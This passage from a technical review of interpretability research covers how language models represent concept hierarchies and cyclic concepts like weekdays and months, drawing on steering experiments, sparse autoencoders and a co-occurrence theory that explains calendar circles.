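The second row is hierarchical orthogonality. When it holds, the cosine in the first row equals the parent's length divided by the child's. A cosine of 0.72 therefore makes the child 1.39 times as long as the parent, and the step between them 0.96 times as long as the parent. Together with the third row, this implies that two siblings should have a cosine of about 0.37. The calculation treats the averages as if they described one typical family, but the result agrees with Shang and colleagues' plots, where the sibling cosine is positive and smaller than the parent-child cosine.

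If k siblings formed a regular simplex centred on their parent, the cosine in the third row would be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four siblings and −0.25 for five. The measured −0.30 lies between these values, but it is an average over families of different sizes, so we can't infer from it whether any particular family forms a regular simplex.

At every layer, the vector for a parent concept is on average perpendicular to the step from parent to child, although individual pairs deviate. Shang and colleagues plot the cosine between the parent vector and this step for each pair in Gemma-2B, Mistral-7B and two image models, and all four distributions are symmetric around zero.

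### How much of the pattern is arithmetic

As a control, Shang and colleagues replace the parent with a random concept, and they conclude that the pattern isn't a generic property of concept pairs. This control has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' random parents, because any two perpendicular vectors of equal length also give −0.71 in the second row.

The parent's vector may also be the average of its children's vectors. Shang and colleagues define a concept as the average over its members, but they don't specify whether the members of "dog" include those of "corgi". If they do, and each child is weighted by its number of members, the inner products between the parent and the steps to its children average to zero whatever the vectors are. The steps, weighted the same way, also sum to zero, so they must point partly away from one another. When the parent is computed this way from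 four meaningless vectors, the result is a right angle between parent and step and a sibling cosine close to the measured one (last column of the table).

The first row would still be informative. Four perpendicular vectors give a cosine of 0.50 between child and parent, and the measured 0.72 is higher because siblings resemble one another. So the evidence is the similarity of siblings, as it was for the unembedding vectors. In some cases, siblings could be similar only because their names share a word. Averaging over tokens would make the vectors for "golden retriever" and "Labrador retriever" similar even in a model with no information about dogs.

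Untrained networks would be a good control for all of this. Shang and colleagues used them, but for a different measurement. They rotate one model's activations to match another's, then compare the step between two concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog". The cosine is 0.91 on average between pairs of language models and 0.49 between a language model and an image model. For untrained networks, they report only the corresponding result for individual images and captions, which is close to zero. Training therefore determines much of how inputs lie relative to one another. But they drew the concept pairs at random, so few can have been parent and child.

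MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, is one of the image models with a right angle on average. It doesn't predict words, so Park and colleagues' requirement on the odds between next words can't explain its right angle. Either networks arrange categories this way for some more general reason, or the right angle comes from the averaging. Computing the parent and the child from separate samples, as Park and colleagues did at the output, would help to tell which explanation is right.

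### Linear maps from child to parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ask whether a linear formula can recover the parent concept from the child's activation, and whether changing the activation accordingly changes the model's answer. They don't address the question of angles. Their concepts include names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method can't handle.

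In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they take the activation *s* of the child's last token at layer 12 and the average activation *o* of the parent's tokens at layer 21. They approximate the computation in between by

R(*s*) = W*s* + *b*,

where W is the average derivative of the later activation with respect to the earlier one, over eight examples. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own map, so the step from city to country has a different W from the step from country to region. They then run the map backwards. The vector for a parent such as "Japan" is

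*v* = W<sup>†</sup>(*o* − *b*),

averaged over the examples with that parent and rescaled to length 1. Here W<sup>†</sup> is an approximate inverse that keeps only the 160 strongest directions. The result is a direction in the space of the children's activations, and the predicted parent of "Osaka" is the one whose vector has the largest inner product with the activation for "Osaka".

Sakata and colleagues tested this on locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, using only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. They also kept whole branches of each hierarchy out of training. For example, they trained the map for locations on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa. This works because the formula can produce a vector for "Japan" from the activation for "Japan" alone.

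The steering test subtracted the vector of the true parent from the child's activation at every layer and added the vector of another parent. A trial counted as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. Steering changed the answer for Silvassa, a city in India, from India to Japan, but the answer for LeBron James stayed at "basketball player" despite steering toward "tennis player".

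The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those for a simpler method that uses the average of the children's activations as the parent's vector.

| Domain | Correct parent, linear map | Correct parent, average of children | Successful steering, linear map | Successful steering, average of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
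| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, scored between the two methods in every column, even though it had seen some of the test data. Averages steered the model only weakly, which matters for Shang and colleagues' results because their concept vectors are also averages. The angles between a vector and those of related concepts can follow a clear pattern even if adding the vector to an activation has little effect.

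Some of this weakness came from the multiple-choice prompts used for the table's results. When Sakata and colleagues used plain sentences of the form "X is a Y" in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, steering by averages succeeded for 47% of organisms, compared with 16% in the multiple-choice format. This fits with Hu and colleagues' finding that a change of context moved each word's activation in its own direction, which they observed a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through several models. A concept vector computed from one kind of prompt may therefore work poorly with another.

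The models also differed. On the facts that all four tested models knew, the results for organisms were:

| Model | Correct parent | Successful steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may rely on representations that are not linear. With two models from each family, we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of family, but the fall from 65% to 12% is a reason not to assume that results from small models hold for large ones.

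### Reading a hierarchy and using it

Reading and steering also gave different results when Sakata and colleagues applied a map trained on one domain to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps often still identified the right parents, but steering became much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. The directions that affect the answer therefore differ partly from those that carry the information, and they depend more on the domain. Within a domain, identification and steering both worked best when the map kept about 150 to 250 directions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions.

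They argue that the domains nevertheless share a shape. They compared the sets of parent vectors using persistent homology, which records the distances at which a set of points joins up into clusters and loops. The average difference between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews. Processing could account for some of this gap, because the parent vectors had gone through the inverse map and been rescaled to length 1, while the nouns' activations came straight from the model.

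The steering results are good evidence that activations in these layers affect which parent the model names. They don't test hierarchical orthogonality, because that prediction depends on the lengths of vectors and Sakata and colleagues' vectors all have length 1. Sakata and colleagues also didn't test whether a model uses the levels together. If steering changes a city's country from India to Japan, a further measurement is needed to show whether the model also changes the city's region from Southern to Eastern Asia while keeping it in Asia. Park and colleagues' theory is about this kind of side effect.

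### Sparse autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Researchers can also build the hierarchy into a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a list of thousands. Its encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder adds them up. Longer lists give more accurate sums, but they tend to split a broad feature like "dog" into many narrow ones.

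Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) based the sparse autoencoder in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* on Park and colleagues' theory, and the two teams share two members. In that theory, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a step that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The autoencoder has a top level of broad features, each with its own smaller autoencoder for the steps. Each smaller autoencoder works in only four or eight dimensions, runs only when its parent feature is active, and adds one step at a time.

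The design doesn't force the step to be at a right angle to the parent, because the matrices that place the steps in the full space can learn any direction, including one along the parent. Muchane and colleagues do add a penalty among the top-level features, based on the earlier result that separable concepts are perpendicular. It pushes the encoder's vector for each feature to be at a right angle to the decoder's vector for every other feature, so that "dog" being active doesn't make "marriage" look active too.

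This condition is weaker than requiring the features themselves to be at right angles. Suppose the decoder's vectors are (2, 0) for "animal" and (2, 2) for "mammal", which are 45 degrees apart. The encoder can still reduce the penalty to zero by using (1, −1) and (0, 1), respectively. An exact solution like this is possible only when there are at least as many dimensions as features, and the autoencoders here have thousands more features than dimensions.

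Muchane and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features, as expected, since the steps give it extra capacity. It also had fewer duplicate features. When they compared the eight strongest features for the same sentence in English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for a standard autoencoder. One of their examples is a broad feature for marriage with separate steps for divorce and engagement. Such examples are encouraging but don't show that Gemma organises the concepts in two levels, because the autoencoder's design lets a step appear only with its parent.

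They tested what the penalty contributes by removing it from a smaller autoencoder trained on Gemma's whitened unembedding vectors and comparing the features for words like "Queen" and "Chicago" by eye. They saw no clear difference in how interpretable or hierarchical the features were, but kept the penalty in the main version because it reduces the number of features that never become active. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the hierarchy depends on the penalty, but it covers only the output layer, has no numerical score, and provides no evidence about the angle between a parent and its steps.

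Removing the whitening had a much larger effect, leaving the features without any coherent meaning. Muchane and colleagues rescaled each activation vector from layer 20 to length 1 and measured errors by ordinary distance. They suggest that a different measure of error might make the layer-20 features much easier to interpret too, but they don't propose one for the inner layers.

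## Circles for weekdays and months in Mistral and Llama

Muchane and colleagues built a predicted shape into their sparse autoencoder. A year earlier, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used ordinary sparse autoencoders to look for shapes already present in the models' activations. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They showed that moving an activation around such a circle changes how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answer questions about the calendar.

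### Adding numbers by adding angles

Researchers had already seen circles in small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as the hours do on a clock. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained a transformer on such sums in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022). After 1,000 steps it had memorised the training sums but got only about 10% of new sums right. By 20,000 steps it got all the new sums right, and the vectors for the numbers had developed a regular structure. In a simpler network that used two-dimensional vectors to add modulo 11, the vectors formed a circle.

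A circle suits these sums because angles wrap round as weekdays do, so adding angles needs no separate rule for passing the end of the week. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is 51.4 degrees (a seventh of a turn) further on, Thursday is at 154.3 degrees and five days are a turn of 257.1 degrees. The sum is 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, so five days from Thursday is Tuesday.

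A network that stores the cosine and sine of each angle can obtain those of the sum from two identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this calculation in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Its lookup table turns each number into sines and cosines, which the layer combines into the sines and cosines of a + b. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score that depends on cos(a + b − c), which is largest when c is the right answer.

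The network does this on five circles at once. Consecutive numbers are 14/113 of a turn apart on one circle and 35/113 on another. A single circle would barely separate 113 answers, because the closest wrong answer would have a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right one. For seven days, the closest wrong answer has a cosine of 0.62, so one circle could be enough. The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the frequencies of these five circles, but its performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies.

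Researchers call this method the "clock". In another method, the "pizza", the network adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. Pairs of points with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. Both methods use the same circle, so finding a circle doesn't show how a network adds.

It is less obvious why training should produce equal angles, since the training data gives only the right answers, not the order of the numbers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stops the output layers from memorising individual pairs and so pushes the vectors into circles or grids. But these networks were trained only on modular addition, while "Thursday" appears in a language model's training data mostly in sentences that involve no sums.

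### Features that need two dimensions

One could describe a circle as two ordinary features, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a definition of a feature that really takes two dimensions. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to some of the inputs, for example to every text that mentions a day. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into lower-dimensional parts in one of two ways:

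- The parts are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Engels and colleagues call such a feature separable and suggest latitude and longitude as an example.
- The inputs fall into separate groups, and one group varies in fewer dimensions than the whole. This is a mixture. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one breed is active at a time.

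A category whose members form a simplex is a mixture in this sense. So "mammal", "bird" and "fish" would count as several one-dimensional features, even though their vectors form a triangle.

Real activations never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each. The separability index is the minimum mutual information between the two coordinates, in bits, over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. For a thin circle it is well above zero, because knowing the horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions.

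The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a straight line:

M<sub>ε</sub>(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²]),

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. They set ε to 0.1, which makes the band extend a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line to either side. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

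Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475 for the weekdays in GPT-2. If the seven days were equally common and sat at the corners of a regular heptagon, the best band would contain two of them, giving a mixture index of 0.29. The real points are therefore less evenly spread than that, though both scores are better than those of a typical group of features in GPT-2.

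A problem with the strict definition is that it counts the heptagon as a mixture, because any two of its seven corners lie on a line. The same is true of any finite set of points. Only a feature that takes a continuous range of values can be strictly irreducible, so it matters whether the weekday feature takes values between Monday and Tuesday.

Engels and colleagues use the definition to revise a common view that activations are sums of many one-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular directions. In their version, some features span planes or larger flat spaces, which are also nearly perpendicular to one another. They object only to the assumption that every feature has one dimension. A weekday circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a plane.

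### Searching sparse autoencoders for circles

A circle should appear in a sparse autoencoder as a cluster of similar features, even though each feature is a single direction. Training penalises the autoencoder for having many features active at once, and if it used only two features for a circle, both would be active for nearly every point. It can do better by learning many features spread around the circle and using only a few for each point. Neighbouring features then have similar vectors.

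Engels and colleagues therefore began their search by grouping features according to the cosine between their vectors. For each group, they rebuilt the activations from its features alone, ignoring tokens on which none of them was active, and plotted the result along its principal components. When they tested this method on artificial data containing two circles in perpendicular planes, it recovered both almost exactly.

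Researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and inspected about 500 of the clusters. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they sorted 65,536 features into about 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000. They found circles for the days and months again, but no other clear case.

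The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the features are active, and the circle gets larger as that activity increases, so the full shape is more like a cone. In Mistral, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January. Neither word names a day or a month, which suggests that a word's position on the circle depends on the time it refers to.

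Engels and colleagues could not have identified the circles from the scores alone. When they ranked GPT-2's 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. With a different combination, the months fell to 105th. Some higher-scoring clusters have no obvious interpretation, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether these contain meaningful shapes they failed to recognise.

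The search is also better at finding shapes that a person can recognise in a two-dimensional plot, and would easily miss one that needs four dimensions. One of the researchers wrote in a comment on the post *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that interesting geometry didn't seem to be everywhere in these models, but that this might be because of the method or the size of the models.

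### Two calendar tasks

Engels and colleagues then looked for a task in which a model might use the circles. They used 49 prompts of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a day and a duration from one to seven days. Another 144 prompts had the form "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", one for each combination of a month and a duration from one to twelve months. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest score among the seven days or twelve months.

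| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 (59%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 (63%) | 125 of 144 (87%) |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 (16%) | 10 of 144 (7%) |
| Guessing | 7 of 49 (14%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing at these sums, so the circles can't come from an ability to do them. The statistics of text offer an explanation that doesn't involve arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues wrote the same sums as "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", Mistral and Llama did no better than a trivial baseline. So their method for calendar sums isn't a general method for modular addition that they can apply to any prompt.

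The paper lists every wrong answer, and the errors only partly fit the idea of adding angles. Mistral was one day too early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and one month too early in 17 of its 19 month errors, as if it had stopped one step short on the circle. But a duration of seven days is a full turn, which leaves the angle unchanged, so it should be among the easiest cases for a model that adds angles on a weekday circle. Mistral got all seven of these prompts wrong, although it got 11 of 12 right for a duration of twelve months, which is also a full turn.

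Llama's errors on weekdays look even less like a rotation. Of its 20 wrong answers, 18 were "Tuesday" or "Thursday". It answered "Tuesday" for every duration from one to six days after Thursday, so its correct answer for five days may have been luck.

Both models' activations form circles on these prompts. Engels and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the activations on the day or month token in each of the 32 layers. The circle appears in many layers, including layer 30 of Mistral for weekdays and layer 5 of Llama for months. In those layers, it accounts for more of the variation between prompts than anything else. In other layers, the plots also contain lines, largely because the duration comes before the day or month in the prompt and so can affect that token's activation.

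The day accounts for much of the variation, as expected, since the prompts differ only in the day and the duration. The order of the days is more informative, because the principal components are computed without using the names of the days.

### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues changed the position of the day or month on it and observed the answer. For weekdays, the procedure has four steps:

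1. Take the activation x for the day token at one layer in every prompt, and keep its first five principal components, Wx.
2. Fit a linear map P from these five numbers to the plane, so that day number α lands as close as possible to (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
3. In a prompt about Monday, for example, replace the position in the plane by the point for Thursday, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.
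4. Run the remaining layers and compare the score of the original answer with that of the answer for Thursday.

If x̄ is the average activation and P<sup>+</sup> maps the plane back into the five dimensions, the new activation is

x* = x̄ + W<sup>⊤</sup>P<sup>+</sup>(circle(α′) − PWx̄),

where circle(α′) is the point for the new day. The formula uses no activation from a prompt about Thursday, only Thursday's place on an ideal circle. With six new days for each of the 49 prompts, this gives 294 trials for weekdays, and eleven new months for each of the 144 prompts give 1,584 trials for months.

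They compared this with three other interventions. The first replaced the whole activation at that layer with the one from the prompt about the new day, which should have about the largest effect possible. The second replaced only the five principal components. The third replaced the whole activation with the average, which removes the information about the day.

In the early layers of both models, changing the position on the circle had almost as much effect on both tasks as replacing the whole activation. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, because by then the model had copied the day to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer.

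Changing the circle usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, even though the circle lies within them. This is probably because changing the circle also sets the rest of the activation to its average, whereas replacing the components leaves the rest unchanged, including any second copy of the original day. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the circle carries more information than the five components.

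To check that the result didn't depend on a plane fitted to these prompts, Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in Mistral with the plane from the sparse autoencoder's weekday cluster, which they had found without using the task. They still had to fit the positions of the days within that plane. The table gives the average score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer scores higher on average.

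| Plane, found at layer 8 | Intervention at layer 8 | Intervention at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the prompts | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| From the sparse autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, a difference of −2.58 makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original, and −2.01 makes it about 7 times as probable. At layer 6, the fitted plane does not make the new answer more probable than the original, but the autoencoder's plane works as well as it does at layer 8. The model may therefore represent the days in a stable plane that the autoencoder captures better than the fit does.

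These experiments show that the plane affects the answer. Engels and colleagues wrote "Yes, the circle is causal!" on their conference poster, which is a stronger claim.

However, the interventions don't show that the model depends on the days being on a circle. If the seven days were all equally far apart, at the corners of a regular simplex in six dimensions, we could still find a plane onto which they project as a regular heptagon, in any order we like. Fitting a plane and moving points within it could then work too. Fitting the plane to the days in a scrambled order would be a useful control, but the paper's baselines don't include it. The best evidence for the circle remains the order of the days in the principal components.

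Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, for durations of two to five days, and recorded the day with the highest score. They conclude that the angle encodes the day. Adding angles would require this, but the result could also come from a simpler mechanism, in which later layers compute the position's inner product with seven fixed directions and select the largest. Doubling the distance from the centre would double all seven inner products without changing which is largest, so the answer would still depend only on the angle.

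A later paper, Goodfire's *Manifold steering*, also reports a weekday circle in Llama's activations and another in its output behaviour. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models.

### Tracing the answer through the layers

To do the calculation, the model has to combine the day with the duration, and two parts of each transformer layer could contribute. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Engels and colleagues took 40 pairs of prompts that differed only in the day or only in the duration, and copied the output of one part at one token from one prompt into the other.

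The results suggest that MLPs first process the day and the duration at their own tokens, a few attention heads then copy both to the last token, and MLPs at that token produce the answer at around layers 20 to 25.

The answer doesn't form a visible circle in the leading principal components at the last token, because the day and the duration also affect the activation. To remove these effects, Engels and colleagues used regression to fit each activation as the sum of one vector for the day and one for the duration, then subtracted the fit. The subtraction leaves a circle of answers intact because every day occurs with every duration, so the answers' positions on the circle average to zero for each day and each duration. At layer 25 of Mistral, the remainder formed a very clear circle with the answers in order.

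They used the same regression to check that attention doesn't compute the answer. If the day and the duration separately account for a head's output, then the head is only passing them on. They report that adding the answer to the regression explains almost nothing more before layer 25. This is true of most of the heads they list, but for one head in layer 19, adding the answer raises the share of variance explained from 40% to 66%. That head has only a small effect on the output, so the exception may not matter much.

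Engels and colleagues suggest that the late MLPs may use the clock or the pizza method. The circle of answers is compatible with both, but also with a lookup table of day and duration pairs, provided that the vectors for the answers lie on a circle. Adding angles would require the model to represent the duration as an angle, but the interventions changed only the day or month, so they didn't test this. The circle at layer 25 doesn't explain Mistral's errors, because it is labelled with the correct answers even for the 18 prompts that Mistral got wrong. Later work on Llama points to a mechanism based on base-10 numbers.

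### Early and late on the same day

The activations on the calendar prompts form seven or twelve groups, with none in between. Engels and colleagues tested whether the space between two days also has a meaning, as it would if the circle represented continuous time. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven days.

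The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. A general effect of the word "late" couldn't easily produce this pattern. If "late" added the same vector to every activation, all seven points would move in the same direction across the plane. That direction is forwards around the circle for some days and backwards for others.

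The evidence is two plots from one layer of one model, with no measure of how large or consistent the shifts are. Engels and colleagues also didn't test whether a point between Monday and Tuesday affects what Mistral writes. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) later examined the space between days in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that leave open which of two days is meant.

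## Deriving the circles from which words occur together

In a 2026 paper on symmetry in language statistics, Karkada and colleagues derive the calendar circles from word counts. This could explain why GPT-2 has the circles even though it cannot do calendar arithmetic. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are as closely associated as June and August. They prove that word vectors fitted to such counts lie on a closed loop.

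### From equal intervals to sines and cosines

The derivation uses only part of M*, the table of departures from chance co-occurrence: the rows and columns for L words that form a cycle, numbered in order. Under the assumption that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry, the entry for two words is a function C(d) of the number of steps d between them, counted the shorter way round. Each row of this smaller table is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

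The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Give word i the value cos(2πni/L), which completes n waves over the cycle, and multiply the table by this list. The two words that are d steps before and after word i both have the entry C(d), so together they contribute

C(d) [cos(2πn(i − d)/L) + cos(2πn(i + d)/L)] = 2C(d) cos(2πnd/L) · cos(2πni/L).

The right-hand side is the original value for word i times a number that is the same for every word. This is true for every d, so the list is an eigenvector. If L is odd, its eigenvalue is

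λ<sub>n</sub> = C(0) + 2 Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/L),

where the sum runs over d from 1 to (L − 1)/2. The sine wave with the same n has the same eigenvalue. In the word2vec theory, a word's coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue, so each n gives word i the two coordinates

√(2λ<sub>n</sub>/L) cos(2πni/L) and √(2λ<sub>n</sub>/L) sin(2πni/L).

These place the words on a circle. For n = 1 the words go around once, in calendar order, and for n = 2 they go around twice. A list that gives every word the same value is also an eigenvector, but it disappears when we subtract the average before computing principal components.

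The full proposition also covers grids in two or more dimensions and holds for any function C. It requires the vectors to have enough coordinates to reproduce all of M*, and M* to have no negative eigenvalues. Translation symmetry alone doesn't make the n = 1 circle the largest. For example, if days three steps apart occurred together more often than consecutive days, a plot of the first two principal components would show a circle with the days in the wrong order.

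### Seven days as an example

Suppose that the entry of M* is 1 for a day with itself, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for days that are one, two and three steps apart. These values are invented, and the calculation is not from the paper. The first eigenvalue is

λ<sub>1</sub> = 1 + 2(0.5 × 0.623 − 0.25 × 0.223 − 0.125 × 0.901) = 1.29.

The table gives the results for all three circles. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

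| Waves per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance | Radius | Monday's neighbours on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 61% | 0.61 | Sunday, Tuesday |
| 2 | 0.48 | 23% | 0.37 | Thursday, Friday |
| 3 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.32 | Wednesday, Saturday |

A plot of the first two principal components would show a perfect circle, although 39% of the variance lies outside that plane. The third component rises and falls twice during the week, which bends the circle into a saddle. The shape is a saddle because the height is a difference of two squares, by the identity cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ. Researchers call this shape a Pringle, after the crisp, and call the smaller, faster waves ripples.

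The example also shows that a circle can be close to a simplex. If every pair of different days had the same entry, all the eigenvalues in the table would be equal, and the days would form a regular simplex in which no circle stands out. With the invented values, the seven days still form a simplex, but its sides have different lengths. Thursday is 1.32 times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, whereas on a flat circle it would be 2.25 times as far. So the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues plotted may be a six-dimensional shape projected onto the plane where it is widest.

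### The exponential kernel

For months, Karkada and colleagues use a kernel that shrinks by a constant factor q with each month of separation. A text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after, so they add up the contributions of all the ways round the year. The eigenvalues are then proportional to

(1 − q²) / (1 − 2q cos(2πn/L) + q²).

With q = 0.5 and seven days, the first circle would have 58% of the variance, slightly less than in the example, which counted only the shorter way round. When a cycle contains many words, such as the 365 dates of the year, the eigenvalues approach

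2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the interval over which the kernel falls to 37% of its value, on a scale that gives the whole cycle a length of 2. Both formulas decrease as n grows, so the circle in calendar order always comes first.

The ripples can't be negligible under this kernel. The first circle's share grows as co-occurrence falls more slowly with time, but in the limit of many words it never exceeds 6/π², or about 61%. The paper doesn't calculate this bound either.

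### Years and other sequences with two ends

Years don't repeat, so the first and last years in a list have neighbours on only one side. The table is no longer circulant, but Karkada and colleagues solve this case too, for the exponential kernel and many closely spaced years. The components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the sequence, and sines and cosines no longer come in pairs with equal eigenvalues.

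If the years run from −1 to 1, the leading component is sin(kx), where k is the smallest positive solution of tan k = −σk. The sine covers between half a wave and a full wave over this range, so it separates early years from late ones. The next component is a cosine that separates the middle years from both ends. Plotted against each other, the two components form an open curve shaped like a horseshoe, and the remaining dimensions contain further waves.

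### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in the same copy of Wikipedia as Nava and Wyart, using much the same method, but kept the 25,000 most common words of any kind, a total of 2.72 billion tokens. The entries for pairs of months depended mainly on the interval between the months, and the averages followed the exponential kernel well, except when a month was paired with itself.

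That exception changes the relative sizes of the circles but not their order, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry of a table adds the same amount to every eigenvalue. In the weekday example, raising the entry for each day with itself from 1 to 1.5 would reduce the first circle's share of the variance from 61% to 49%.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the symmetry holds in a smaller Wikipedia extract of 17 million tokens. The averages for each interval accounted for 87% of the variation among the entries. In the word vectors they computed from these counts, consecutive months were typically 31 degrees apart on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second, close to the predicted 30 and 60. The average cosine between the predicted and actual positions in the first four components was 0.96, compared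 with 0.35 when they shuffled the month names.

A good fit is expected here if the symmetry holds, because the vectors come from the same counts. Language models are a harder test. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt "The month of the year is January", repeated this for the other months, and collected the last token's activation after every layer. The months again form a loop, and the table of their inner products resembles the theoretical one. They made this comparison using plots, whereas Storan and colleagues later computed a score for word vectors.

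The month of May shows a limit of the theory. In Wikipedia "may" is usually a verb, so Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the principal components of the word vectors. In Gemma, May is out of place at every layer if the prompt contains only the name of the month. With the full sentence as context, it moves towards its place on the circle through successive layers. Word2vec has no mechanism for adjusting a word's vector to its context, and the theory doesn't describe how Gemma does this.

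Wikipedia's M* also violates one of the theory's conditions, because about half of its eigenvalues are negative. In an appendix, Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear if the positive and negative parts of the table each have translation symmetry, which they found to be approximately true for months and years. The kernel fitted to M* then gives the wrong overall size for the shape, but the relative sizes of the waves still match the measurements.

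They don't report counts for the days of the week. Saturday and Sunday probably occur together unusually often because they form the weekend, so the symmetry may be weaker for days than for months.

### Known shapes and new predictions

Engels and colleagues had found the circles before the theory explained them. Other researchers had found rippled curves for sequences of numbers, and Gurnee and Tegmark had used linear probes to read years and geographical coordinates from activations. Saxe and colleagues had also derived the link between periodic data and circles in 2019, but for a simple linear network trained on artificial data. Karkada and colleagues derive it for natural text, and their derivation gives the size and frequency of every wave.

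This led to predictions that nobody had tested. If each component is a wave, plotting any two against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. The word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 trace the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage breaks the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues also treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words and found closed curves for the 365 dates.

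The theory also predicts that when a linear probe recovers a year from the leading components, its squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components. A straight line is a sum of waves, so the probe can approximate a year's position on the timeline by combining waves, and each added wave improves the approximation. The error of probes fitted to 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 followed this prediction until the probes had as many components as training examples.

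These tests used word vectors. The closest equivalent test on a language model used the 48 contiguous US states. If the co-occurrence of two states depends on the distance between them, the leading components should vary slowly across the map, for example from east to west. Karkada and colleagues found such patterns in word vectors, in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a text into a single vector. They had to leave out Gemma 2 2B's leading component, which separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest.

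### Circles without pairs of months

If the counts for pairs of months determine the circle, removing them should destroy it. In their abstract, Karkada and colleagues describe testing this by removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. According to the appendix, they left the text unchanged and set every entry for a pair of months in the table M* to 0, the chance level. This is a smaller change, because deleting the sentences would also remove the other words in them, such as "snow" in a sentence about December and January.

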